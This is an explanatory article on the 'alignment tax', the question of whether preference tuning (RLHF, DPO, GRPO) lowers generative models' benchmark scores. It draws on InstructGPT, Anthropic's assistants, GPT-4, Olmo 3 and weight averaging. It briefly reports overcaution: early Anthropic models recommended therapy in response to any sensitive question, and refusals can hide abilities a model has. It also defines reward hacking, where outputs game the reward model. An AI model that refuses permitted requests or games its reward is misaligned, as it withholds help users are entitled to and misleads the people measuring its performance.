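# Does tuning generative models toward human preferences cost them ability? The alignment tax in text, image and video generation

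## What preference tuning does and how a loss of ability is measured

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of programs that generate text, images or video. Developers first train the program to imitate a very large collection of examples. They then collect judgments about which of its outputs people prefer, and adjust the program to produce the preferred kind more often. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT went through this stage, and so did many image and video generators.

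Preference tuning can reduce a model's abilities. A tuned language model may score lower on an exam than it did before, and a tuned image generator may return nearly the same picture every time. Researchers call a drop like this, on a measure other than human preference, an alignment tax. The size of the tax, and sometimes whether there is one, depends on what researchers measure and which earlier version of the model they compare with.

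### From imitation to preference

A generator takes a prompt x and draws an output y from a probability distribution p(y|x), the probability of y given x, so the same prompt can yield different outputs. A language model builds its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities.

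Pretraining comes before preference tuning. For a language model, it means predicting the next token across a very large body of text, and most of the model's knowledge comes from it. But a model that continues text plausibly won't necessarily answer a question, since on many web pages a question is followed by another question. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis, credits pretraining with the language understanding that dialogue needs, and notes that a helpful assistant typically requires further phases of training.

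Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the training sequence that became the usual template. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained language model, and hired about 40 contractors. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate written demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of another 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that scores outputs as a stand-in for human judgment. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning, on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, to make the language model produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Here, "preference tuning" means what comes after supervised fine-tuning, because supervised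 fine-tuning is still imitation, only of better examples. Ouyang and colleagues stated that they had aligned the model to the preferences of their labelers and researchers, not to human values at large.

Most image and video generators work differently from text generators. During training, as Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, developers add random noise to a real picture step by step until nothing recognizable remains, and the network learns to reverse the steps. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the prompt guiding each step. Different starting noise gives a different picture. Many systems work on a compressed version of the image to save computation. Flow models, which are closely related, learn a velocity, meaning the direction and speed to move at each point on the path from noise to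 picture. Video generators denoise a block of frames together. Preference tuning then works much as it does for text, though researchers have studied it far less. In a July 2025 count, Liu and colleagues found that 98% of alignment studies concerned language models and 2% concerned diffusion models.

### The reward and the penalty

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a grade. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns such comparisons into scores. It supposes that every output has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference:

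P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output about a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. To train a reward model, developers adjust its scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula. A score has no meaning by itself because the formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every output for a given prompt would leave the probabilities unchanged.

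The next step is to raise the reward without letting the model wander too far from where it started. Write p₀ for the base model, the version before preference tuning, and p for the version in training. The standard objective is to maximize

average reward of outputs drawn from p − β · KL(p ‖ p₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)) over outputs drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate. The number β sets how much a given amount of drift costs. This objective has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives in the same form (with τ in place of β):

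p⋆(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(p ‖ p⋆). The first term doesn't depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best p is p⋆.

Suppose the base model gives two answers equal probability, and one has a reward higher by 1. With β = 1, the optimum favors the higher-reward answer 73 to 27. With β = 0.1, the ratio becomes e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, so a weak penalty can leave almost no variety. If the base model gives an output zero probability, the optimum does too, however high the reward. On any prompt where all outputs earn the same reward, p⋆ equals p₀.

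Because of that last property, the ideal solution need not damage anything that doesn't affect the reward. Real training falls short of the ideal in at least two ways. First, the formula treats each prompt separately, but one set of weights serves every prompt, so an update made to improve chat also shifts the probabilities on arithmetic problems. This kind of loss is called forgetting. Second, the reward model makes mistakes, and the exponential amplifies them along with its correct scores. Past some point the score keeps rising while the outputs stop improving, which is called over-optimization or reward hacking. Even if training reached the ideal solution, it would concentrate probability on high-scoring outputs, which can also be a loss if people wanted the rest.

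Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts by solving the formula above for the reward, which gives r = β log(p⋆/p₀) + β log Z. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the intractable Z cancels. What remains is an ordinary loss on pairs of a preferred output A and a rejected output B:

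−log σ( β log[p(A|x)/p₀(A|x)] − β log[p(B|x)/p₀(B|x)] ).

Training widens the gap between the two terms, so the preferred output can become less probable as long as the rejected one loses more probability. According to *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), the match between the two methods depends on an implicit assumption, so the shared algebra doesn't guarantee the same model in practice. DPO also needs preference pairs, whereas policy-gradient methods (the family of reinforcement learning used in RLHF) accept any reward, including one from an automatic check, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

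GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, belongs to that family. PPO, the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to remove the need for this network. The model produces a group of outputs for the same prompt, and each output's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers to a math problem are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with clipping to limit the change and usually a KL penalty as well. If all eight answers are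 right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the average, so the group provides no training signal.

GRPO is a method for training a model on a reward, whatever the reward's source. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses it with rewards from a program that checks answers, while the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits it with improving both agreement with human preferences and benchmark scores.

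All of these methods can be adapted to image models. PPO treats the path from noise to image as a sequence of actions, and GRPO compares a group of such paths (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*). DPO for diffusion models compares the network's denoising predictions with those of a frozen copy of the base model.

### From a general cost to a subtraction

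The idea of an alignment tax originally covered much more than a drop in benchmark scores. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that building an aligned advanced AI takes extra code and extra testing. The version on the Alignment Forum claims that a responsible project would need at least 50% more time than a reckless one, or two years more, whichever is less. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what a person wants and one that is merely competent. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* still uses the broad sense, counting developer time and computing power along with lost performance.

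In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used "alignment tax" to mean weaker performance by an aligned model than by a raw one on the same evaluations, which they could test directly. The next year, Ouyang and colleagues applied the term to drops in public test scores during RLHF. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, separated three meanings in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A "performance tax" is a regression against an unaligned baseline, and the other two taxes are the expense of alignment work and the delay before release. A performance tax can be negative, when tuning raises a score.

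Two papers from 2026 write the narrow sense as a subtraction. For Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, the tax is Φ(before) − Φ(after), where Φ is a score on a general set of tests. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, specify the score. They take K benchmarks that do not overlap with the tuning data, put each result on a scale from 0 to 1, and average:

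C(model) = (1/K) · (sum of the K scores), and tax = C(before) − C(after).

A positive result means the model got worse. Kim and colleagues call this quantity catastrophic forgetting, which implies a cause, but the subtraction alone doesn't show whether the loss came from forgetting or something else.

The condition about overlap and the choice of tests to average both matter. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports scores on four benchmarks for two models with an adjustable strength of alignment. MMLU and CMMLU are broad exams in English and Chinese, GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. The last column gives the unweighted average of the four scores.

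| Model and alignment strength | MMLU | CMMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, strength 0 | 59.78 | 47.56 | 57.01 | 54.29 | 54.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, strength 2 | 60.01 | 48.04 | 54.74 | 61.07 | 55.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, strength 0 | 71.39 | 81.84 | 82.22 | 56.37 | 72.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, strength 2 | 69.31 | 80.49 | 65.50 | 61.05 | 69.09 |

A single average is a poor guide to how tuning affected either model. By the averaging formula, Llama's tax is negative, meaning its average score rose, by 1.3 points. But the paper attributes the rise on TruthfulQA to a reward that favored honesty, along with helpfulness and harmlessness, so that test arguably measures what the tuning was meant to improve rather than a side effect. Without TruthfulQA, Llama's average falls by about half a point. Qwen's average loss of 3.9 points includes a fall of nearly 17 points in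 grade-school math.

The data can matter as much as the method. Kim and colleagues sorted preference pairs into four groups, roughly by how lopsided the base model's probabilities for the two responses were, and tuned on each group separately. Tuning on the least and most lopsided groups raised agreement with human preferences by the same 3.33 points, but the tax was 0.08 points for one and 0.84 for the other. Both taxes are small, but DPO itself doesn't explain the difference between them.

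Leike instead proposed measuring the loss by the extra computation the tuned model needs at the time of use to regain its old score. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. (The post gives 40% for its other example, four answers on a tenth of tasks; counting only the extra answers, as in the first example, gives 30%.) A customer may care more about the cost of this extra computation than about benchmark points. The measure assumes that someone can tell which answer is better, and it has no finite value for an ability that more attempts won't restore.

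### Accuracy, variety and calibration

A benchmark score usually measures accuracy, the share of tasks a model gets right. For image generators, the closest equivalent is a test such as GenEval, which automatically checks whether a picture has the objects, counts, colors and positions the prompt asked for. Variety can only be measured across many outputs. Researchers call it diversity collapse when a tuned model gives nearly the same output across samples or prompts where the base model varied. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In Askell and colleagues' example, a calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence.

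Tuning can raise accuracy while reducing variety and worsening calibration. For example, a base model might answer each of 100 yes-or-no questions one way 70% of the time and the other way 30%, with its more frequent answer correct on 70 of the questions. Its confidence is then well calibrated, and a single answer drawn per question is correct 58% of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If tuning makes the model always give its more frequent answer, accuracy rises to 70%. But its answers to a given question no longer vary, and it becomes overconfident because it assigns 100% probability to answers that are wrong 30% of the time.

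A tester who scored only each model's most probable answer would have recorded 70% both times and reported no alignment tax. We therefore can't tell from a report of "no loss on benchmarks" whether tuning reduced variety or worsened calibration, unless someone also measured them.

### Reading a measured loss

Papers measure the loss of ability against different baselines. Sun and colleagues define the tax against a pretrained model, but their experiments begin with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Their figure therefore measures the loss from one more round of safety training and leaves out any loss from the earlier tuning. Using a purely pretrained baseline can hide harm from preference tuning. The pretrained model may fail a test because it doesn't stick to the question-and-answer format, and the gain when supervised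 fine-tuning fixes this can offset a loss from preference tuning.

The reward may come from a direct human judgment, a learned stand-in such as a reward model, or an automatic check such as comparing a final answer with the known solution. A learned stand-in is the most exposed to over-optimization, since training in effect searches for outputs that it scores too highly. *DeepSeekMath* describes the KL penalty as the standard defense. An automatic check is harder to exploit on the point it checks, but it measures nothing else.

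Human judgment is also an imperfect measure of ability. When contractors compared Askell and colleagues' models head to head, ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in the network) but barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers suspected that the contractors, who had only simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly, were missing a difference in ability between the two largest models.

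A lost ability may have been erased from the weights or only suppressed, meaning it's still there but harder to bring out. Telling which has happened is the hardest thing to do. Among the explanations that Kim and colleagues collect from earlier work, "weight interference" suggests erasure, because new training overwrote weights the old skill relied on. "Routing failure" suggests suppression, because the skill survives but the usual prompt no longer leads to it. Refusal is a simple case of suppression. A model that declines a chemistry question scores zero on it even if it could have answered it correctly. Sun and colleagues list poorly calibrated refusals among the possible sources of the tax, along with gradient interference, the clash between training updates that their own method targets.

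Some experiments can help distinguish suppressed ability from lost ability. If a different prompt restores the score, the ability was only suppressed, because prompting changes no weights. If brief retraining restores it much faster than the base model first learned it, suppression is likely but not certain. Recovery after moving the weights partway back toward the base model is weaker evidence of suppression, because the move itself puts back some of what tuning removed. If nothing restores the score, the ability may be gone, or researchers may not have found the right prompt yet.

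Askell and colleagues showed that a model's test scores can fall without any change to its weights. They placed a long prompt before each test, made up of 14 invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. On two sets of Python programming problems, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions moved scores by much more than the prompt did, so a difference of a point or two before and after tuning on such a test may be due more to the question's format than to the tuning.

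## InstructGPT and the first language assistants: benchmark scores that fell or rose

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each tuned a family of language models with RLHF and compared test scores before and after. OpenAI's largest model scored lower on several public tests after tuning, while Anthropic's largest models scored higher on most of the tests Anthropic used. Developers train assistants differently now, so neither result describes a current model, but people still cite both in debates about the alignment tax.

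### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues called their tuned GPT-3 models InstructGPT. The models came in three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters), and the team ran public tests on the model at each stage. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension. SQuADv2 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, and DROP questions often require comparing or counting figures in the passage. In HellaSwag, the model chooses which of four continuations of a short description makes sense. The team also tested translation from French to English. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the question, while a few-shot prompt puts solved examples first.

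These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
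| French to English | few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

With zero-shot prompts, the model after plain RLHF scored about 21 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2, 14 on DROP, 15 on translation and 4 on HellaSwag. But accuracy rose from 56% to 70% on a test of whether a statement follows from a passage. On TruthfulQA, with an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 75%.

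Some of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning, before the preference stage. On zero-shot DROP, most of it had appeared by then, whereas on SQuADv2 and translation most of it came later. Subtracting one column from the other gives only a rough figure for the preference stage, because RLHF started from a different supervised model than the one in the table. The model it started from had gone through the demonstrations twice instead of 16 times, with 10% pretraining data mixed in.

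Some of the loss may also be an artifact of scoring, but probably not all of it. The reading tests count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, so a model that replies in a full sentence can score lower than one that gives a bare phrase. Few-shot prompts, however, include solved examples that show the model what style to use, and the few-shot loss on SQuADv2 was still 18 points. The HellaSwag score also fell, and answer style can't affect that test because it only checks which continuation the model assigns the highest probability.

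Meanwhile the contractors who judged the outputs preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT (the version in the last column) to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. The tuned model could do better in these comparisons despite its benchmark losses because the benchmarks covered a small part of what customers did with the model. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of use, and open-ended writing and brainstorming about 57%.

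### Mixing pretraining text back in

To repair the losses, Ouyang and colleagues kept training the model on ordinary text while they trained it on the reward. The objective became

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ) ] + γ · average of log p(z).

The first average, over customer prompts x and the model's answers y, is the usual reward with a KL penalty, where p₀ is the supervised model and β is 0.02. The second average, over passages z drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data, rewards the model for still predicting them well. For each small batch, the team computed the change in weights that would raise the reward, then the change that would improve prediction of the pretraining text. They multiplied the second change by γ = 27.8, added it to the first and updated the model. Over the run, they used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model generated.

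The mix raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's and brought few-shot SQuADv2 back level with GPT-3. Translation scores stayed 3 to 5 points below GPT-3's, zero-shot SQuADv2 more than 4 points below and zero-shot DROP 12 points below. Contractors liked the model trained with the mix about as much as the one trained without it. But the mix reversed a little of tuning's gain on TruthfulQA, where the score fell from 75% to 69%. It also didn't entirely stop scores from falling during training. When the team trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its DROP and SQuADv2 scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

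The team also tried a simpler repair on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β to strengthen the KL penalty without adding the pretraining term. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the normal value, the DROP and SQuADv2 scores didn't fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. In the pretraining-mix runs, any γ of 20 or more restored both benchmark scores.

The penalty probably worked less well than mixing in pretraining text because it compares the model with its reference only on answers to the training prompts. It doesn't directly measure how the model handles a DROP passage, so the model can lose that skill while the measured divergence stays small. The penalty also opposes the reward on the very answers that the reward is meant to change, whereas pretraining text covers a much wider range of material and mostly leaves those answers alone. The choice of reference is a less likely explanation.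 The supervised model had already lost some ability, but using GPT-3 as the reference instead gave similar results.

### Anthropic's seven sizes

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful one. RLHF began from models that Anthropic had trained to behave as if they had read a prompt describing a polite assistant, without a stage of imitating human demonstrations.

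The team averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and word prediction. In the small models, accuracy fell after RLHF. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, it rose with zero-shot prompts and held steady with few-shot prompts. The large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

Bai and colleagues suspected that large models forget less when they learn something new. They also noted two features of their setup that may have favored large models. Nearly all the human feedback was on replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so small models learned from judgments of text unlike their own. The multiple-choice format also listed the options explicitly, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

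Size doesn't explain InstructGPT's results. Before pretraining data was mixed in, tuning lowered the zero-shot SQuADv2 score by 7 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 11 at 6 billion and 21 at 175 billion, which left the largest tuned model with a lower score than the smallest. On HellaSwag, OpenAI's largest model lost 4 points while Anthropic's gained. Anthropic's KL penalty doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the team set it so low that they thought it might be unnecessary. The projects also differed in their training prompts, reward models and starting points, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences, so I put little weight on either paper as evidence about size alone.

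Anthropic also tested programming by applying the same conversational RLHF, which involved almost no code, to models that had received extra training on Python. On HumanEval, where the model completes a function from its description, small models got worse and larger ones got better. The 52-billion-parameter model improved even with up to 100 attempts per problem. But the untuned code model did slightly better still when its prompt included a couple of code examples.

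### GPT-4's exams

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the RLHF model on the multiple-choice sections of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining and that RLHF didn't significantly change it.

Individual scores moved much more than the average. Thirteen rose and 15 fell. Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry, one of the US exams for high-school students taking college-level courses, went from 58% to 72%, while AP microeconomics went from 90% to 77%. Some of these changes are surely due to chance. A rise from 20% to 32% on the AMC 12, a high-school mathematics contest with 25 questions, amounts to three more right answers. The scores show that RLHF made little difference on average, but not whether it changed the model's grasp of particular subjects.

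OpenAI's prompts included solved problems with explanations, so the base model didn't have to work out what kind of reply the testers wanted. The company left essay questions out of the comparison because the way it posed them probably favored a model that could follow instructions. The result therefore measures accuracy under helpful prompting, and doesn't cover writing or whether the model's confidence stayed calibrated.

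### The argument for a negative tax

A pretrained model can have an ability that it doesn't always show when prompted. In an example from Ouyang and colleagues, the prompt contains a short program and asks what one of its variables is for. In the sample they print, GPT-3 continues with four multiple-choice options, as if writing a quiz. InstructGPT explains the variable, though not quite correctly. GPT-3 did answer this question about half the time, so it already had the ability, and tuning made that ability easier to elicit.

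*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an online essay, builds on results like these to argue that some alignment methods make a model more capable. Its main example is RLHF. The essay points out that all the leading developers adopted RLHF, probably because they needed it to compete rather than because they feared a catastrophe, and that GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model.

Whether this counts as a gain in ability depends on which scores we compare. A few-shot score for the base model estimates what it can do once examples have shown it the task, while a zero-shot score for the tuned model shows what a user gets by simply asking. Comparing the two can't separate a change in ability from a change in how easy that ability is to use, so we need to test both models with both kinds of prompt. If tuning raises the zero-shot score but doesn't change the few-shot score, it has probably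 made existing ability easier to use without adding any.

Anthropic's large models fit this pattern, as do GPT-4's exam scores, which stayed level, and the Python model that did as well with a good prompt as with RLHF. The contractors' preferences fit it partly. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt 71% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, those are gaps of 1.7 and 0.9, so the prompt closed about half the distance between the two models. But InstructGPT without the pretraining mix lost ability on the reading tests with either kind of prompt, which is a real tax by any of these standards.

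The tax on the large early models was often negative for someone who types a question and wants an answer, and closer to zero for a developer who can write good prompts. Every company adopted RLHF, but that doesn't settle whether it reduces ability, because customers may simply like the outputs better, which is what RLHF trains for.

Commenters on the essay raised a different problem. RLHF usually rewards both helpfulness and harmlessness, and one commenter guessed that rewarding only helpfulness would leave a model at least as capable. If so, the gain comes from rewarding helpfulness, and rewarding harmlessness still has a downside. Bai and colleagues saw such a downside early in their project. Many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. The team blamed too much training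 on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, and increased the share of helpfulness prompts.

Another commenter on the essay observed that alignment work could make AI more useful on average while safe advanced AI remained harder to build than dangerous AI, and the authors agreed. Benchmark scores are relevant only to the claim about usefulness.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

*Tulu 3* (2024) reports that developers have added more training rounds, synthetic data and new algorithms since InstructGPT, but that most successful developers publish little about their methods. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception and releases its models after each stage of training. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses stage-by-stage releases to follow three base models through their later training, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 versions of one 7-billion-parameter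 model.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's own report, gives scores on the same tests after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The difference between the first two sets of scores shows the effect of the preference stage alone. The scores are for the "Think" versions of the models, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

| Test | 7B, before DPO | 7B, after DPO | 32B, before DPO | 32B, after DPO |
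|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 20.8 | 24.7 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| MMLU (broad exam) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 85.3 | 85.2 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 30.0 | 28.3 | 37.0 | 34.4 |
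| AlpacaEval (chat, automatic judge) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 69.1 | 78.6 |

Two of the full suite's 17 scores, AlpacaEval and a safety score, are close to what preference tuning normally aims to improve. The average of the other 15 rose by 1.9 points in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger, so the tax for this stage was negative on average. But both models got worse at following precise instructions, such as length or format limits that a program can check. The smaller model's 2-point loss on MATH also looks real, because scores on that test typically varied by only about a quarter of a point between runs.

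No person chose between the answers in the DPO data behind these gains. For each of 200,000 prompts, the preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker model. Many of the prompts concerned mathematics, code or science. The team also tried several learning rates and dataset sizes and used the test suite to choose among the resulting models, which tends to discard versions with a large alignment tax. The results therefore show that training on pairs doesn't have to reduce ability, but they don't show what happens when the pairs reflect what people like.

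The contrast between good and weak answers mattered more than the quality of the good ones. A development version of the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3 over ten tests. Training it to imitate the Qwen3 32B answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers paired with the weak ones raised it to 72.9. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned from better examples and had nothing left to gain by imitation, but could still learn from the difference between good and bad reasoning.

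DPO may also have added ability here, not just made existing ability easier to reach. On AIME problems, the researchers measured how often at least one of several attempts was right, and this rate rose after DPO. If tuning only made the model more consistent, the rate should change little once the number of attempts is large, because the untuned model would eventually solve the same problems. This is better evidence of added ability than anything in the 2022 papers, though only for competition mathematics and a limited number of attempts.

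The final stage used reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks that could be checked automatically, including following precise instructions. It raised the larger model's IFEval score from 80.6 to 89.0, more than reversing an earlier drop. But the AlpacaEval chat score, which DPO had raised to 78.6, fell to 74.2. When the team ran this stage for about three times as long, IFBench reached 68.1 and AlpacaEval fell to 69.1, the same as before DPO.

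## Averaging weights before and after tuning: what language models forget and recover

OpenAI mixed pretraining text into RLHF and recovered much of the ability InstructGPT had lost, but this takes extra training and access to the original data. Averaging a model's weights from before and after preference tuning requires neither. In several open models, the average recovered part of the lost ability and kept much of what the models had gained from tuning. Some averages even scored higher than both of the models they combined.

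### How tuning on preferences damages other skills

Each training step moves the weights a small distance in the direction that improves the preference objective. Call that direction g, and call h the direction that would most improve translation. To a first approximation, the step changes the translation score by the step size times g · h, the dot product of the two directions. If they partly agree, translation improves for free. If they are at right angles, it stays the same, and if they partly oppose each other, it gets worse. The preference objective doesn't include the translation score, so nothing stops the damage from building up over many steps. (One family of repairs, gradient projection, removes the conflicting part of each step.)

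Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, argue that the KL penalty can't prevent this, because it covers only the prompts in the preference data. They also blame training in separate stages. For a simplified language model, they prove that on some datasets, DPO followed by supervised fine-tuning stays a fixed distance from the best compromise between the two objectives, however long each stage runs. In a small worked example, training on one objective at a time missed weights that were good for both.

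Their alternative trains in a single stage, choosing at random, with preset odds, whether each step uses a preference pair or a demonstration. On Llama 3 8B, this method and a variant that chooses adaptively beat the two-stage sequence by up to 3% on MMLU. The gain supports the idea that some forgetting comes from the order of training rather than a real conflict between the goals.

### What OpenLLaMA-3B lost as its reward rose

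In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked forgetting throughout preference tuning. They first fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They used this version as their baseline, so the tax they measured excludes any ability lost in supervised fine-tuning. They then tuned it on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic.

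Their main method was rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those 2,048 answers. They ran ten rounds, starting each new round with the updated model. They also tested PPO and DPO.

The tests resembled those OpenAI used for InstructGPT. They covered common sense and school-exam questions (ARC, RACE and PIQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), and French-to-English translation. Reading and translation scores kept falling as the reward rose. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell, so raising the reward and preserving ability do not seem to have conflicted early in tuning. Lin and colleagues call the tax pronounced, but they present the OpenLLaMA results as curves rather than a table of losses, which makes the size of the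 trade-off less clear than its shape.

To compare remedies, they plotted each resulting model's reward against its score on the older skills. A remedy is better if its models keep more of the older skills at the same reward. A remedy that only moves the model back along the original curve is no better than stopping the tuning earlier.

### Why the usual remedies also cost reward

Lin and colleagues tried most of the standard defenses against forgetting:

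- stopping after two, four, six or eight rounds
- penalizing the distance that the weights moved
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which restricts training to a small family of weight changes
- distillation, which penalizes the model when its outputs differ from the old model's
- a stronger KL penalty, which they tested with PPO.

These remedies reduced the forgetting but also lowered reward, probably because they limit change in general rather than targeting the changes that caused the forgetting. A penalty on weight movement applies equally to changes that make answers more helpful and changes that damage translation. Early stopping prevents everything the model would have learned in later rounds, good and bad.

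Replay, which mixes old training data into the new training, does use such information. It resembles OpenAI's pretraining mix, and Lin and colleagues could test it because OpenLLaMA's pretraining data is public. They used up to four times as much old data as preference data. Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but lost to it on common sense and translation. The researchers suspect that the sample was too small to cover every skill. Four times their 400 million tokens of preference data is 1.6 billion tokens, or a little over 0.1% of the 1.2 trillion in pretraining. (The paper gives even smaller shares, 0.01% and 0.03%.)

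### The averaging formula and why it works

Write θ_before for the weights before preference tuning and θ_after for the weights afterward. The averaged model is

θ = a · θ_after + (1 − a) · θ_before,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. If tuning moved some weight from 0.50 to 0.70, then a = 0.5 sets it to 0.60. The calculation requires no further training, and developers can make a whole series of models from one tuning run by changing a.

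Lin and colleagues found that averaging gives a better trade-off than it would if reward and translation both changed in a straight line with a. In that case, going halfway back to the model before tuning would recover half the lost translation ability but give up half the gain in reward. Averaging also gave a better trade-off than nearly all the other methods across a range of settings, and it beat the KL penalty for PPO.

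Their explanation starts from a simplified classifier that relies on n features, each of which fails with some probability. Suppose two such classifiers do similar tasks and have n₀ features in common. Averaging them strengthens the signal behind the right answer by a factor of

√( 2n / (n + n₀) ).

The factor is 1.41 with no features in common, 1.15 with half in common, and 1 with all in common, in which case averaging achieves nothing. Averaging helps because two different sets of features are less likely to fail together. If the tasks are unrelated, it doesn't help even when the features differ.

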